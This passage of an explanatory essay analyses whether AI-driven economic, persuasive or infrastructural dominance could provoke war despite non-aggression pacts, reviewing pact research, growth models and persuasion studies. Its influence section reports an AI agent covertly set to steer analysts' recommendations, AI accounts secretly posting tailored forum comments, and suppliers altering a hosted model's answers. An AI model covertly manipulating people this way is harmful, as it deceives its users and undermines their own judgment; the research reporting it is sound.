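# Whether Rivals Would Treat Non-Military AI Dominance as Grounds for War, and What That Does to No-Attack Pacts

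## What a no-attack pact promises and what it leaves open

A no-attack pact, historically called a non-aggression pact, is an agreement in which states promise not to use armed force against each other. Its signatories commit to less than the members of a military alliance such as NATO, because they don't have to defend each other. They also need not have been at war with each other first, as the parties to a ceasefire have. The most famous example is the treaty that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union concluded in August 1939, which Germany unambiguously broke by invading the Soviet Union in June 1941.

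Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make one signatory far richer and more capable than the other, and that state might then come to dominate its partner without using force. Both governments would have kept their promise, but the weaker one might still conclude that it had lost what it signed the pact to protect. It is unclear whether it would then go to war, and the value of no-attack pacts between AI powers depends a good deal on whether it would.

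### A pact kept to the letter

Suppose two states with nuclear weapons, each producing a fifth of the world's output, sign a pact not to attack each other. One of them, the leader, then pulls ahead in AI. Its economy starts to grow by 25 percent a year, while the rest of the world, including the other signatory (the rival), grows by 3 percent. In the eighth year the leader passes half of world output. After fifteen years it produces more than four-fifths, and the rival's share has fallen from 20 percent to under 5, even though the rival's economy has grown by more than half since the signing. By then the rival's banks, hospitals and power grid run on the leader's computing, and the leader has not used military force.

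These growth rates are arbitrary, and a smaller gap between them would produce the same result later. The leader ends up with non-military dominance, meaning enough power over another state, gained without armed force, that the other state can no longer refuse the leader's important demands. A state can gain such dominance through growth, influence over its rival's politics, or control of its rival's infrastructure.

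Saying that the leader has broken the pact could mean at least three things: that it has broken the pact in law, that the rival's government would say so, or that the rival would attack over the grievance. One can be true without the others. A government may concede that the leader has kept its word and still attack out of fear. It may also denounce the leader as a cheat at the United Nations but do nothing, because the leader's missiles can still destroy its cities. If it does attack, it will probably claim a breach in substance, meaning that the leader has defeated the pact's purpose while keeping to its wording. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that claim had caused the war or whether officials had drafted it afterwards.

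### Why a rival might strike anyway

If the rival attacks in the sixth year, while it still has some chance of winning, it is fighting a preventive war, meaning one begun because the attacker expects to be weaker later. In 1934, Adolf Hitler worried that other European powers would start such a war against Germany before its army was fit to fight, as the political scientist Alexander Lanoszka recounts in *Non-aggression pacts* (2025).

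A state launches a pre-emptive attack out of a much more immediate fear, that the other side is about to strike. It might do so when its radar shows bombers taking off. A no-attack pact can reduce this fear, because if both sides keep it and can see each other keeping it, neither has much reason to think an attack is hours away. The pact doesn't similarly reduce the fear behind preventive war, because the leader keeps growing as before.

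The two states could try to bargain their way out. In the second year, for example, the leader might offer the rival a fixed share of everything its AI systems will earn in the fifteenth. Even if the offer is sincere, both governments know that by then the rival will have no way to collect. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to break it and cannot now prove that it won't. *Allying for Peace* (Long, Nordstrom and Baek, 2007), a study of treaty promises, describes the same mechanism, in which the prospect of a better bargaining position later can wreck an agreement now.

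The most extreme lead is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to allow complete world domination. A leader would have this advantage if its AI could locate and disable all of a rival's missiles and submarines before any of them fired. Economic dominance alone is not enough, because a state can depend on the leader for its payments system and medicines and still be able to destroy the leader's capital city. The dangerous period may therefore be the one before the leader gains such an advantage, because the rival still has usable weapons and can foresee that they will become useless.

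### Why negotiators ban attack and leave ambition alone

Negotiators, whether diplomats or AI systems acting for governments, have a decent reason to prefer a pact that forbids only attack, even though such a narrow pact can look like poor drafting. Each side can check for itself whether the other has kept the promise, and each knows that the other can do the same. A state can usually tell from its own satellites, its radar and the damage on the ground that someone has bombed it, and it can retaliate without waiting for a court to rule.

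A promise about aims has none of these properties. If two states agreed not to seek dominance over each other, compliance would be hard to check, because a state bent on domination would at first build much the same data centres as one that wanted cheaper medicine. Asking governments about their aims would not help either. In the bargaining theory that Long and colleagues draw on, governments have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Aims are even harder to inspect than strength, since inspectors can at least count missiles. Aims also change when governments change. A ban on seeking dominance would also give each side an excuse to cancel the pact whenever the other prospered.

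A similar problem arose in the 1920s, when experts debated the meaning of "aggression". Lanoszka writes that they worried governments would use a clear definition as propaganda, and that hostile ones would design their actions to fall just outside it. The definition that the Soviet Union and its neighbours agreed on in London in 1933 covered only declarations of war and acts involving armed force: invading another state, attacking its forces, blockading its coasts, and supporting armed bands that invade it.

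The narrow ban also has unclear cases. A state whose power stations fail one night may spend weeks working out whether a foreign cyberattack caused the failure and who launched it. Still, it is easier to tell whether a state has attacked than whether its ambition has become a threat. The drawback is that the promise covers nothing the leader did in those fifteen years.

### Do the pacts reduce conflict?

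Political scientists have tried to measure whether no-attack pacts keep the peace, and their results conflict.

The best-known case in favour comes from a 2010 study by Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme, which Lanoszka summarises. They argue that when governments that are still rivals publish a written promise not to fight, each exposes itself to what the literature calls audience costs. If it breaks its word, foreign governments become warier of dealing with it, and supporters at home may feel that it has stained the nation's honour. Wanting to avoid these costs gives each government another reason to keep the peace. Mattes and Vonnahme looked at 75 pacts between states that had a realistic chance of fighting each other, and found that the pacts were associated with less militarised conflict, though the effect weakens over time. This is a problem in the scenario above, because the leader's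 advantage compounds over the same years in which the pact's effect weakens.

Long and colleagues asked which promises go with longer peace, a question closer to the one a treaty drafter faces. They took pairs of allied states between 1816 and 2001, counting as allies even states bound only by a no-attack promise, and recorded how long each pair went before both sides used military force against each other. Of 3,695 spells of alliance, 135 ended that way. They then scored the treaties from 0 to 3, with a point each for promising not to use force, not to help the partner's enemies at home or abroad, and not to interfere in the partner's domestic affairs. Each additional point went with a 37 percent lower risk of conflict at any given time, and all three points with a 75 percent lower risk. (The larger figure follows from the smaller, as three successive cuts of 37 percent leave 0.63 × 0.63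 × 0.63, or about a quarter, of the original risk.)

This is the most useful number in the literature for anyone drafting a pact between AI powers, because one of the promises covers something other than violence. A bare no-attack pact scores 1 on the scale. A pact that also forbids meddling in the other side's politics scores 2, and the extra clause would cover at least some of what the leader might do. But the scale gives every promise the same weight, so we can't tell from the headline figures how much of the benefit comes from the clause on interference. The sample also leaves out pairs with no alliance, so the study can't show how a pact compares with no treaty at all, only how stronger treaties compare with weaker ones.

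More elaborate treaties did not always work better. Treaties that set up a standing arbitration commission were associated with more than three times the risk of conflict found with treaties that did not. Long and colleagues suggest that governments may build such bodies when they are desperate, and that the underlying quarrel then overwhelms them. That seems plausible, and it is a reason for caution about the whole literature, since states do not sign treaties at random.

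Lupu and Poast (2016) argue in *Team of former rivals* that a no-attack pact does little for the two governments that sign it, because they already know they are no longer enemies. They sign it to show others that the rivalry is over, since investors, trading partners and the friends of either side may fear that the fighting will resume. If that is right, states sign after the danger has passed.

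To test the idea, they compared 137 pacts from 1900 to 2001 with 10,531 randomly drawn groups of states that signed nothing. For each group they calculated the share of possible pairs of states whose rivalry had ended within the past ten years. This share averaged 0.037 among the groups that signed and 0.007 among those that did not, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?*, which summarises the study. After adjusting for shared threats, type of government, distance and other factors, they found that a pact was more than five times as likely when the share was 1 as when it was 0. Two states form only one pair, so for them this result compares countries that have recently ended a rivalry with countries that have not.

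*Aid for Non-aggression* (Williams, 2025) added a condition to this theory. Outsiders might dismiss a pledge as empty words, so the paper tested whether money makes it believable. Using records of 30 donor countries and more than 150 recipients from 1991 onwards, it found that donors gave more aid to countries with which they had a no-attack pledge. Third countries then traded more with the two partners, and foreign investors put more money into the recipient, but only in proportion to the aid, and the pledge alone had little effect.

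Other researchers have found that no-attack pacts do not reduce conflict, or that they are linked to more of it. Lanoszka cites a 2007 study by Brett Ashley Leeds and Mattes for the first finding, and work by Alan Sabrosky (1980) and by Douglas Gibler and John Vasquez (1998) for the second. Volker Krause and J. David Singer reported in 2001 that major powers were more likely to start military conflicts against their no-attack partners than against states with which they had no alliance.

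Some of this disagreement probably comes from which states sign. Jack Levy argued in 1981, as Long and colleagues note, that states sign such treaties when they have a high chance of fighting each other. A researcher who compares those states with pairs unlikely to fight, such as Portugal and Peru, will find that pacts are associated with war, even if every pact made war less likely. Lupu and Poast's theory implies the opposite bias. If governments sign after they have made peace, researchers will credit the pact with a calm it did not cause. The data include both kinds of signatory, so the average result depends on the proportion of each.

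A study of territorial disputes suggests that what a government gives up in a treaty may matter more than a promise not to attack. Stanford FSI's *Claims, treaties, and resolution of territorial disputes* reports that Kenneth Schultz and Jennifer Jones examined 141 pairs of states that had clashed over territory at least once between 1816 and 2001. In 94 of the pairs, the two governments made some legal commitment to settle the dispute. A binding agreement on territory went with a roughly 70 percent lower chance of later armed conflict over it, whereas governments violated simple no-attack pacts more often. Schultz and Jones lean towards the view that territorial treaties screen their signatories, because a government gives up its legal claim only if it no longer much wants to fight for the land, but they say the evidence for this is still unclear. If they are right, a bare no-attack pact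 is a weak screen, because a government can sign one without giving up anything it wants.

### Lanoszka's objection to the data

Lanoszka's complaint is more basic. He thinks the researchers have been counting the wrong treaties.

Only 29 of the 137 agreements in Lupu and Poast's data are called non-aggression pacts. Many of the others are friendship treaties, in which states open diplomatic relations and promise to cooperate on things like fisheries, ports and student exchanges. These treaties may include a line renouncing force, but they are seldom meant to manage a rivalry. Of the 33 friendship treaties in the data from 1991 onwards, 25 involve a former Soviet republic, and the treaty between Belarus and Kazakhstan is typical. These were new states establishing relations with one another, and they had often been on the same side for decades, so their treaties are weak evidence about former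 rivals.

He finds other entries that don't belong on the list. Fifteen are peace treaties or attempted ceasefires, including the Camp David Accords and the Dayton Accords. The list also includes the agreements behind two regional organisations, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Economic Community of West African States. At least six more entries are too ambiguous to classify. He also objects to classifying no-attack pacts as alliances. By that rule, South Korea would have two allies, the United States and North Korea, because the two Koreas signed a no-attack pact in 1991.

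Excluding the friendship treaties leaves 29 treaties called non-aggression pacts. States signed 22 of these between 1925 and 1941, mostly in Europe. The Soviet Union signed twelve and Nazi Germany six, with the 1939 treaty counting for both. Seventeen of the 22 had at least one signatory state that had not existed before 1918.

Lanoszka attributes the pattern to the politics of the time. Before the First World War, governments treated war as a lawful tool of policy and had little use for treaties renouncing it. Afterwards the League of Nations, the 1928 Kellogg–Briand Pact and a wider revulsion against war made peaceful language valuable, most of all to the governments with the least peaceful plans. Germany and the Soviet Union both wanted to overturn the borders of eastern Europe but were not yet ready to fight for them. Signing pacts with their neighbours one at a time made them look more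 moderate than they were and made it harder for an opposing coalition to form. Lanoszka calls this a wedge strategy. Their behaviour fits badly with the theory that governments keep promises for fear of embarrassment, since neither Hitler nor Stalin had much to fear from a disappointed public.

Poland and the Baltic states signed pacts with Germany and the Soviet Union mostly because they had few better options. The Baltic states had no great power to protect them, and Poland had begun to doubt that France would fight on its behalf. Poland's leader, Józef Piłsudski, signed a ten-year declaration with Germany in 1934 to gain time, though he doubted that good relations would last even five years. He remarked that having pacts with both Berlin and Moscow meant sitting on "two stools", and that Poland had to know which it would fall off first.

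Two further problems affect any statistics built on these treaties. Researchers count the pacts that states signed and miss those that fell through, such as the one Lithuania negotiated with Germany in the mid-1930s. The pacts also influenced one another, whereas the standard methods assume each case is independent. For example, Piłsudski extended his pledge to Moscow soon after making the one to Berlin, to reassure the Soviets.

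Much of this is persuasive, although the count of 29 is stricter than it needs to be. Lanoszka himself accepts that a treaty's content matters more than its title, so a friendship treaty that renounces force should count too. His article also reinterprets the pacts but does not re-estimate their effect on war. It therefore weakens the case for the positive findings of Mattes and Vonnahme and of Long and colleagues without refuting them.

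### What carries over to AI powers

Very little of this record involves states that resemble the two in the scenario. The closest case is a 1992 agreement between the United States and Russia, which Williams treats as the most significant no-attack pledge of recent times. The agreement was mainly about securing nuclear weapons, but in it both countries confirmed that they would refrain from the threat or use of force against each other. American aid to Russia went from nothing to well over a billion dollars a year. Lanoszka, who finds only a handful of true pacts after 1991 and calls the Korean one the clearest, would presumably ask whether one paragraph in a weapons agreement makes a no-attack pact. The two governments also signed it just after their rivalry had ended, whereas a pact between AI powers would more likely come during one. Mattes and Vonnahme's theory of ongoing rivalries is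 therefore a better guide to such a pact than Lupu and Poast's.

Studies of the pacts' effects also measure only armed conflict. Long and colleagues, for example, count a treaty as having failed when both signatories use military force against each other, so the scenario's fifteen years of peace without incidents would count as a success. None of the studies records whether one signatory ended up running the other's economy or choosing its ministers, so we can't use them to estimate how often a peaceful takeover has happened under a no-attack pact, or to learn how the losing side reacted. Answering those questions requires studying individual cases.

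One lesson of the interwar pacts still seems to apply. Germany wanted a pact in 1934 because it was weak, expected to become strong, and needed its neighbours to leave it alone in the meantime. A state that expects to win an AI race is in a similar position, whatever its intentions, because the pact rules out the one move that could reliably stop it. Its rival can see this too. The rival may still sign to gain time, as Piłsudski did, but delay helps the faster-growing state more.

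## Three ways to dominate a rival without attacking it

The scenario of the two nuclear states assumes that AI makes the leader's economy grow far faster than everyone else's. It is far from settled that this could happen, or that a leader could gain a comparable hold over a rival through its politics or infrastructure. The rival's options also depend on how much warning it gets. A rival that sees dominance coming ten years ahead can build up its own industry or start a war it might win, but one that notices only at the end may be able to do neither.

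### How one economy could outgrow all the others

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a country could dominate a rival through economic outcompetition, which means growing so much faster that the rival's share of world output becomes negligible. Its author, Tom Davidson, calls the piece speculative and holds its conclusions lightly. He notes that in recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every thirty years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large.

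Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, could end this pattern once robots do the physical work as well. A country that gets richer today can build more factories, but it can't quickly produce more workers to staff them. With AGI it could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more of both. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with the equation

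Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y0 is the economy's starting size, t is time, and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. Under this equation an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current size, so the bigger economy always grows faster.

Suppose two economies start at sizes 60 and 40, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. When k multiplied by t reaches 0.015, the larger has grown to 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600 and the smaller to 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100, so the ratio is 6 to 1. At 0.0165, the larger is 6,000 and the smaller about 118, or roughly 51 to 1. Soon afterwards the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe the period before land, energy or the limits of technology slow growth.

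If the larger economy starts out growing at 3 percent a year and the smaller at 2, the ratio of their sizes takes twenty years to rise from 1.5 to 2.25. It then reaches 6 in year 30 and 51 in year 33. For most of that time the smaller state would see a rival that was doing well, and its own growth would be speeding up too, to 5 percent by year 30. Its statisticians would eventually spot the pattern, but by then it would have only a few years to respond.

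Davidson's argument requires output to double every couple of years at some point, but he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. He thinks it's plausible that output could double in weeks near the limits of technology.

### Trade, supply chains, copying and precedent

The equation leaves out trade between countries. When countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the US might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the US to about 70 percent. (An eightfold rise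 from a quarter would exceed total world output, so the comparison only works for the ratio of US output to everyone else's. If that ratio rose from one-third to eight-thirds, the US share would be 73 percent.) The US and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

A second difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on work done in several countries, including the lithography machines built by the Dutch company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to recreate all of it. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what was left, which would put it in a strong position to negotiate. It could perhaps secure terms that avoided the loss but kept it on course to outgrow the others. He finds gradual decoupling more plausible. His answer to the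 difficulty relies on growth being so fast that the leader recovers the loss within weeks or months. Before growth reaches that speed, a two-thirds fall in output would be a catastrophe, and it is hard to imagine an elected government choosing it.

Copying is the objection Davidson takes most seriously. A country at the technological frontier has to make discoveries, while those behind can imitate them. This is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. AI has already followed this pattern. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques that American companies had developed, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a single graph of how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems much easier to build. Foreigners who buy access to a company's model can train their own models on its outputs. Spies and hackers can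 steal technology that isn't for sale, and engineers can take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy.

The leader's own companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so an American AI company would earn the most by selling its systems' labour to those who control these resources. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to use German factories to build new kinds of robot. The robots stay in Germany and build the next generation there. If several American companies compete for the contract, the German firms may also keep most of the profit.

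Davidson's remaining objection is that outgrowing others sets a precedent. If 51 of a hundred people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing then stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop a bloc united by a strong ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent its regions from splitting off. That seems right for a contest between two states, where there may be no bloc to split.

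Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to ban many profitable sales, which would make the whole world poorer, including its own citizens. He thinks a democracy would find this unattractive. He considers the most likely version to be a US-led alliance that extends existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try it.

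Davidson is interested in economic growth partly because it seems to offer dominance without aggressive behaviour. But a leader that has to close its laboratories to foreigners and forbid its companies to export would be doing something its rival could see and resent, which matters a great deal for a no-attack pact. Export bans are usually public and take effect on a known date. The rival would have warning years before the growth figures looked alarming, while it could still fight. A leader that let its technology spread would alarm its rival much less, but it would also be less likely to become dominant.

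Even a very advanced leader would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and rivals that could still copy its technology would then catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that produced 90 percent of world output, and took the same share of the solar system's energy, would keep its lead even after losing its technological advantage. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop any of this.

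### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, formally models the disagreement between Davidson and his critics. A decisive economic advantage is a self-reinforcing economic lead that makes it harder and harder for the follower to catch up. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology (how capable their AI is), deployment (how widely their economies use it) and hardware (how much computing power they have to run it). Some versions add a gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. Together, these gaps determine the income gap.

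If hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has faded, the technology and deployment gaps change as follows:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

The two λ terms describe what each gap does if left alone. They are negative when the follower catches up, for instance by copying. β measures how much a country's AI improves through being used, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages further use. When both λ terms are negative, each gap would close by itself, and the lead grows only if

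β·ρ > λx·λz

so that the loop between use and improvement is stronger than the pull of catching up. For example, if both gaps would otherwise close at 20 percent a year, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades. With both at 0.3 it is 0.09, and the lead grows even though the follower is copying as fast as before.

The lead can grow in two other ways. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, and the technology gap widens whatever happens elsewhere. People usually call this an intelligence explosion. Alternatively, a leader short of hardware may spend its extra income on more of it. The added hardware allows wider use of its AI, which improves the AI and raises the leader's income again. A hardware shortage therefore slows the leader at first but can later protect its lead, because the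 poorer follower can't afford to keep up.

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each simulation covered twenty years, the leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. In about 20 percent of the runs the lead faded and the incomes converged. The share that reached a hundredfold income gap ranged from 39 percent, with a 3-month head start and slow capital, to 62 percent, with a 24-month head start and fast capital. A gap that size implies that the leader grew about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs the lead grew so slowly that the leader's income was on average only 30 percent higher at the end, a gap that hardly any government would treat as an emergency.

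Self-improving AI was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, but this figure, like the others, depends heavily on the chosen ranges. Sytsma drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five runs in eight had self-improving AI from the start, and in this model those runs always diverge. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. If AI won't speed up its own development in this way, the chance of a hundredfold gap under these assumptions is about one in eighteen rather than one in two.

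The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma derives it from estimates of how much automated research would speed up AI software, then assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. He acknowledges that he has no data behind the ranges for β and ρ. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, and it leaves out alliances and most of the ways governments might react. It is useful for showing which conditions produce a runaway lead, but we can't use it to estimate how likely one is.

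### Acting late

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds only after the leader's income reaches five times its own. One response, which he calls full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced computing with measures to slow the leader's investment in hardware. A milder one, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, restarted them from the fivefold point with one of these policies in place, and counted how many no longer reached a hundredfold gap by year 20.

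| Policy begun at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap averted, with self-improving AI | Hundredfold gap averted, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

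If AI is improving itself, medium full-stack denial begun at the fivefold point usually fails, and failed attempts delay the hundredfold gap by less than a year on average. Strong denial begun much earlier worked in about a quarter of these cases. Without self-improvement, a follower that waits still has a good chance.

Even these results may make the follower's position look better than it is. The follower can deny the leader computing or hardware only if it controls something the leader needs, and a state that has fallen fivefold behind may control very little of that kind. The policies Sytsma has in mind look more like those the United States has used against China than anything a weaker power could impose on a stronger one. He also leaves out armed attack, which a government that had read his results might well consider.

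Some leads are also harder for a rival to observe than others. Sytsma recommends watching how fast a country puts AI to use, how much it invests in hardware and how much its systems learn from use. Data centres show up in satellite images and company accounts, so a rival has a fair chance of noticing a lead built on investment. Self-improving AI would begin as faster research inside a few companies, and a foreign government might have only rumours and spies to go on. In the model, a lead built on self-improvement also grows faster, reaching the hundredfold gap in about ten years on average. The rival would therefore get the least warning of this lead, which is also the hardest to reverse.

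A huge income gap does not by itself give the leader dominance. Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can make others obey, and he leaves open how wealth would turn into political or military power. The US economy is already hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, still refuses American demands. A leader would need some way to turn its wealth into power over the rival, and the two remaining routes are ways to do that.

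### Influence operations

An influence operation is an organised effort by one state to change opinion or decisions inside another, often covertly. These operations used to need large staffs who wrote the target country's language well. A language model can now hold thousands of conversations at once, and experiments in 2026 showed that the best models are very persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either an AI model or a person paid to persuade them, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

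The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the models. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

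The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more opinion moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. This would suit a state running an influence operation, which may not care whether its claims are true.

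Other studies from 2026 suggest the effect isn't limited to British policy questions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans, and the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI can change behaviour too. In their fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional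 fundraiser.

These effects are large, but they mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

Chatbot persuasion also requires people to agree to the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single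 open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. A foreign state would be more likely to use the covert method, which had little effect.

Evidence from real campaigns points the same way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7 percent of the voters replied. Even if all of them had moved by the full 12.9 points seen in the experiments, average opinion among the targeted voters would have shifted by about 0.2 points. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign operations that used its models. None of the five operations it described scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the report could only include operations that someone caught, and successful ones may be harder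 to catch. Still, Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects that turning persuasive skill into real influence will be hard.

Shifting opinion by a point or two could decide a close election or referendum, but steering a state requires far more. The winner would still face a parliament, courts, an army and an opposition with AI of its own. The same shift would do even less in a one-party state that blocks foreign platforms and doesn't let voters choose the government. A democracy is therefore more exposed to this route than an authoritarian rival is, and may worry about it more.

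A more promising target might be the people who advise the government. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experienced data analysts to study a policy with the help of an AI agent and make a recommendation. Several decisions had two defensible options, and the researchers secretly set the agent to favour one of them, chosen by coin flip. The analysts went along with the agent 86 percent of the time. More than half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. The sample is small and the choices were all reasonable, so the result doesn't show that an agent could persuade an official to betray the country's interests. But if a finance ministry used a foreign model for most of its analysis, whoever trained the model could influence many small decisions without having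 to persuade anyone openly.

The rival might notice very late. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which 34 AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments on an online forum over four months, tailoring replies to users' apparent age, gender and politics. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended. A government might learn of an operation only after the vote it was meant to influence, and then be unable to prove who ran it or whether it changed the result.

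But this route is the easiest to reverse. Most persuasion fades on its own, and Costello and colleagues found that later corrections undid the rise in conspiracy beliefs. Decisions a government made while opinion was swayed may be harder to undo, for example if it cancelled a weapons programme or handed its power grid's software to a foreign supplier.

### Infrastructure capture

Infrastructure capture means gaining control over systems another state cannot do without, such as computing, payments or energy. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the standard account of how this gives one state power over another. They observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, since newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with agencies able to exploit it, can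 use it against other states by watching what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or by shutting them out (the "chokepoint effect").

One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials used its records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law and American pressure, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil. Banks had joined SWIFT because it was convenient. Although nobody designed it as a weapon, it became useful for coercion once leaving was impractical.

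A country can depend on foreign suppliers for AI chips, cloud services or models, and each gives the supplier a different kind of power. A state that can no longer buy foreign chips keeps the ones it has, so it falls behind over several years as they age. The US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, were meant to work this way. A cloud provider can act much faster, because the customer's data and programs sit on its machines and it can close the account in minutes. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access just as quickly, and may also be able to read the questions that ministries and companies send. It could even leave the service running and change how the model answers, which would turn the result Herdagdelen and colleagues found into a tool of foreign policy.

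A case from India in July 2025 shows how fast a cut-off can happen. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state company Rosneft holds 49 percent. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's access to its email and other services, although India had not joined the sanctions and Nayara said it had paid for its licences. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month. An American company thus disrupted a large Indian business because of a European decision, and the Indian government had no say.

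Nayara lost little, partly because email is easy to replace. The rival in the fifteen-year scenario couldn't move its hospitals, banks and power grid off the leader's computing in a week. It might have no domestic model good enough to take over, and too few chips to run one at that scale. The possibility of a cutoff would then be enough to make the rival's government less willing to refuse the leader.

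The rival could notice this danger earlier than the other two, since its own ministries and companies sign the contracts. But each contract looks harmless. A hospital that buys the best diagnostic system is making a sensible choice, and no single purchase makes the country dependent. To prevent dependence, the government would have to make its citizens use worse or more expensive services for years, even though the leader had never threatened it.

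A rival that acts early can reverse its dependence at a bearable cost. It can keep a second supplier, store its data at home, stockpile chips, and use models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it has downloaded, because nobody can withdraw those remotely. After a decade of dependence, the same steps might take years, and the leader could interrupt them at any time. Using a chokepoint also hurts the leader, because every other customer learns that it might be next and starts looking for alternatives.

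Infrastructure capture also conflicts with outgrowing the world. The leader has to sell AI to its rival to make it dependent, but Davidson's argument suggests that the leader has to withhold AI to stay far ahead. Renting out models that run on servers at home partly solves this, because the rival gets the service without the chips or the weights. But the rival can still train its own models on the outputs, and its manufacturers learn from whatever the AI helps them build. A leader would therefore find it hard to pursue both routes fully. The rival may find it harder to object to being sold AI than to being denied it, even if buying it lets the leader disrupt its hospitals and power grid.

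## When a no-attack pact counts as broken

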